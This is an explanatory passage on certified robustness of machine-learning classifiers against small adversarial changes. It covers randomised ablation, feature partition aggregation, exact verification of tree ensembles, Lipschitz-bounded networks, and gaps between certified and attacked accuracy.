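Keeping more pixels makes the classifier more accurate but less robust. On MNIST, keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% and halved the median certificate to four pixels. The medians cover all test images, with misclassified images ranked below every certificate.

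Levine and Feizi also attacked the MNIST classifier, and their attack needed to change a median of 31 pixels. The smallest change that evades the classifier on a typical digit is therefore between nine and 31 pixels. The attack did not use gradients and ran on only 275 images, so a stronger attack might narrow the range.

### Separate models for separate features

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, propose feature partition aggregation, which avoids random sampling. It divides the features into non-overlapping blocks, trains one model on each block and combines the models' predictions by vote. Changing one feature can therefore alter at most one vote.

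Suppose 25 models vote 19 to 6 for "spam". Each vote the attacker switches narrows the gap of 13 by two, so six switches leave the vote at 13 to 12. No change to six features can therefore alter the outcome. In general, the certified number of features is half the gap, rounded down. The guarantee is certain, and it also covers an attacker who alters the same features throughout the training data.

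The table compares this method with an improved version of randomised ablation. A weather prediction counts as correct if it is within 3 °C of the true temperature, and a house-price prediction counts as correct if it is within 15% of the true price.

| Data | Ablation: median certificate | Accuracy | Partition: median certificate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64.7% | 13 | 62.4% |
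| MNIST | 10 | 93.1% | 12 | 87.2% |
| Weather | 1 | 75.2% | 4 | 76.1% |
| House prices (Ames) | 1 | 67.2% | 3 | 65.5% |

With fewer models, partition aggregation matched ablation's median of 10 pixels on CIFAR-10 and reached 75.0% accuracy. It also certified an image in 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for ablation. On the last two datasets, partition aggregation used boosted trees while ablation had to use linear models, but Hammoudeh and Lowd report that partition aggregation still outperformed ablation when both used linear models.

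A wrong vote cancels a right one, so the certificate is largest when every block contains enough evidence to identify the class alone. A single decisive feature contributes only one vote, so a defender benefits from spreading the evidence over many features. However, dividing the features among models lowers accuracy because each model receives so few. On CIFAR-10, 115 models shared 1,024 pixels, so each classified images from about nine. The models also can't use combinations of features from different blocks. If "free" and "prize" suggest spam only when they occur together, two models that each receive only one of the words will miss the pattern.

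Feature selection limits these certificates. A filter with ten words can have at most ten blocks, so even a unanimous vote certifies at most five changed words. This fits the earlier finding that classifiers with fewer features tend to be easier to evade with sparse changes. But dropping a feature that mostly produces wrong votes could still increase the certificates for individual messages.

### Exact answers for tree ensembles

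The score of a tree ensemble changes only at its thresholds, so there are finitely many cases to check. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turn the search for the smallest evading change into a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers:

1. Give every threshold test a variable that is 1 if the altered input passes it and 0 otherwise.
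2. Require tests on the same feature to agree. An input with fewer than two uses of "free" also has fewer than five.
3. Require each tree to end in exactly one leaf, the one that its tests lead to.
4. Require the leaf values to add up to a score on the other side of the decision boundary.
5. Minimise the distance from the original input in L0, L1, L2 or L∞.

If the solver finishes, its answer is provably the smallest change that evades the classifier. But deciding whether a tree ensemble can reach a given score is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly.

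Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven types of classifier on 100 handwritten 2s and 6s. Boosted trees and random forests were the easiest to evade in all four norms, although their error rates were only 0.25% and 0.20%. The comparison favours the neural network and the RBF support vector machine, because only an approximate attack was available for those two and a better one might have found smaller changes. The linear model trained with an L1 penalty was much easier to evade than the one trained with an L2 penalty, which Kantchelian and colleagues attribute to large weights on a few pixels.

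A quicker method takes the worst leaf that the attacker can reach in each tree and adds up the values. Suppose that a message uses "free" three times, the attacker can change the count by up to two, and two trees give these values:

| Uses of "free" | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

The worst leaves add up to −2, so the quick method can't certify the message. But no single count reaches both leaves, so the lowest possible score is 1 and the message is safe. Such a method never certifies an unsafe input, but it may fail to certify a safe one.

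In 2019, Hongge Chen and colleagues tightened this bound by combining trees in groups and discarding impossible combinations of leaves. That year, Maksym Andriushchenko and Matthias Hein used similar bounds to train boosted trees. For trees with a single split, their calculation is exact under L∞.

Exact verification remains slow for large ensembles. In experiments on six datasets, *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grew exponentially with both the depth and the number of trees, and that boosted trees were far easier to verify than random forests. Hardening a model can slow verification further. When Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on L0 attacks, their solver had not finished searching on a single input after a day.

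### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if changing its input by a distance r never changes its output by more than L × r. Under L2, this gives a certificate from a single run of the network:

radius = (highest logit − second-highest logit) / (√2 × L)

If the top logits are 5 and 3 and L is 1, the radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the higher logit and raises the other by the same amount.

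The Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is hard to calculate. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper limit, but this can be far too high. For ten layers that can each double a change, the limit is 1,024, even if no real input produces an increase close to that. Designers therefore use layers with a constant of 1, often built from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. They also train the network to keep its top logits far apart.

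Brau and colleagues illustrate the difference with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 between its top logits, but changing the image by an L2 distance of about 0.07 was enough to close it. For a Lipschitz-bounded network, the prediction on the same image was certified to hold for changes up to about 0.24.

A certificate can also be wrong if the program that calculates it is flawed. One common algorithm approaches the Lipschitz constant from below, so stopping it early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who exploited flaws in the published code for the GloRo method. The code certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 budget of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that budget.

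### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

LipNeXt, by Hu and colleagues, set records for Lipschitz-bounded networks in 2026. Its largest version for CIFAR-10, trained partly on artificial images, has 512 million weights, and its largest for ImageNet has 2 billion.

| Data | L2 budget | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72/255 (0.28) | 68.6% | 92.7% |
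| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 22.4% | 41.0% |

On ImageNet at a budget of 1.0, randomised smoothing had already reached 37% certified accuracy in 2019, so LipNeXt sacrifices a lot of certified accuracy there for its certainty and speed. Brau and colleagues also caution that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee depends on rounding errors throughout the system.

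The most robust CIFAR-10 network on the RobustBench leaderboard classifies 87.28% of images correctly under attack at an L2 budget of 0.5. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at a slightly smaller budget, so the gap is at least 31 percentage points. The gap is smaller with smoothing, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used in 2022 to certify about 65% at a budget of 0.5. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the RobustBench leader classifies 75.28% correctly under attack, while the best certified result that Bohang Zhang and colleagues reported in 2022 was about 40%.

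These gaps compare different networks, so they don't measure how loose the certificates are. Each gap arises partly because networks that are easy to certify are harder to train well, and partly because the proofs miss some images on which no attack would succeed. A stronger attack could lower the 87.28%, but no attack within the budget can lower the 55.8% if the calculation is correct.

More data helps both kinds of network. Adding artificial images raised a smaller LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the training set adds about five percentage points.

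Progress has been slower under L∞. The leading methods there use interval bound propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value each neuron can take. This loses information about how neurons depend on one another. If two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between −1 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the method only bounds it between −2 and 2.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned four such methods with equal effort. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the oldest methods were still competitive with the newest. Researchers in this area commonly tune their settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the results were worse every time. The certificates for individual test images remain valid, but the published averages overstate how many new images could be certified.

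### Budgets that don't match the attacker's costs

A limit on the norm of a change can exclude easy changes, such as adding unused code to a program, and allow feature vectors that no real object could have. A classifier may therefore fail certification because of an attack that nobody could carry out.

Some certificates better reflect how difficult changes are for real attackers. The mixed-integer program for trees can weight changes to each feature separately and enforce rules such as "exactly one of these categories applies". For text, Brau and colleagues describe certificates that count insertions, deletions and substitutions. If attackers can only add features, monotonic detectors offer a stronger guarantee, which holds for any number of additions.

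Even a suitable norm measures changes to features, not to the object itself. One added sentence can change the counts of ten words, so a certificate that covers changes to only six features doesn't cover it. An attacker may also exploit a bug in the software that extracts the features, as one attack on PDFRate did. A proof about the classifier doesn't cover that software.

Attackers can also exploit words that the model doesn't use as features. If a spammer replaces "prize" and "free" with synonyms that the toy filter doesn't count, the only change in the filter's input is the loss of two spam words. A certificate against a change to one feature would still be valid, but it wouldn't cover this rewording, which changes two.

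Ignoring features can make certificates larger. For example, a filter that labels every message as spam ignores all features, so it has an unlimited certificate for every message. Its certified accuracy is the share of spam in the test data.
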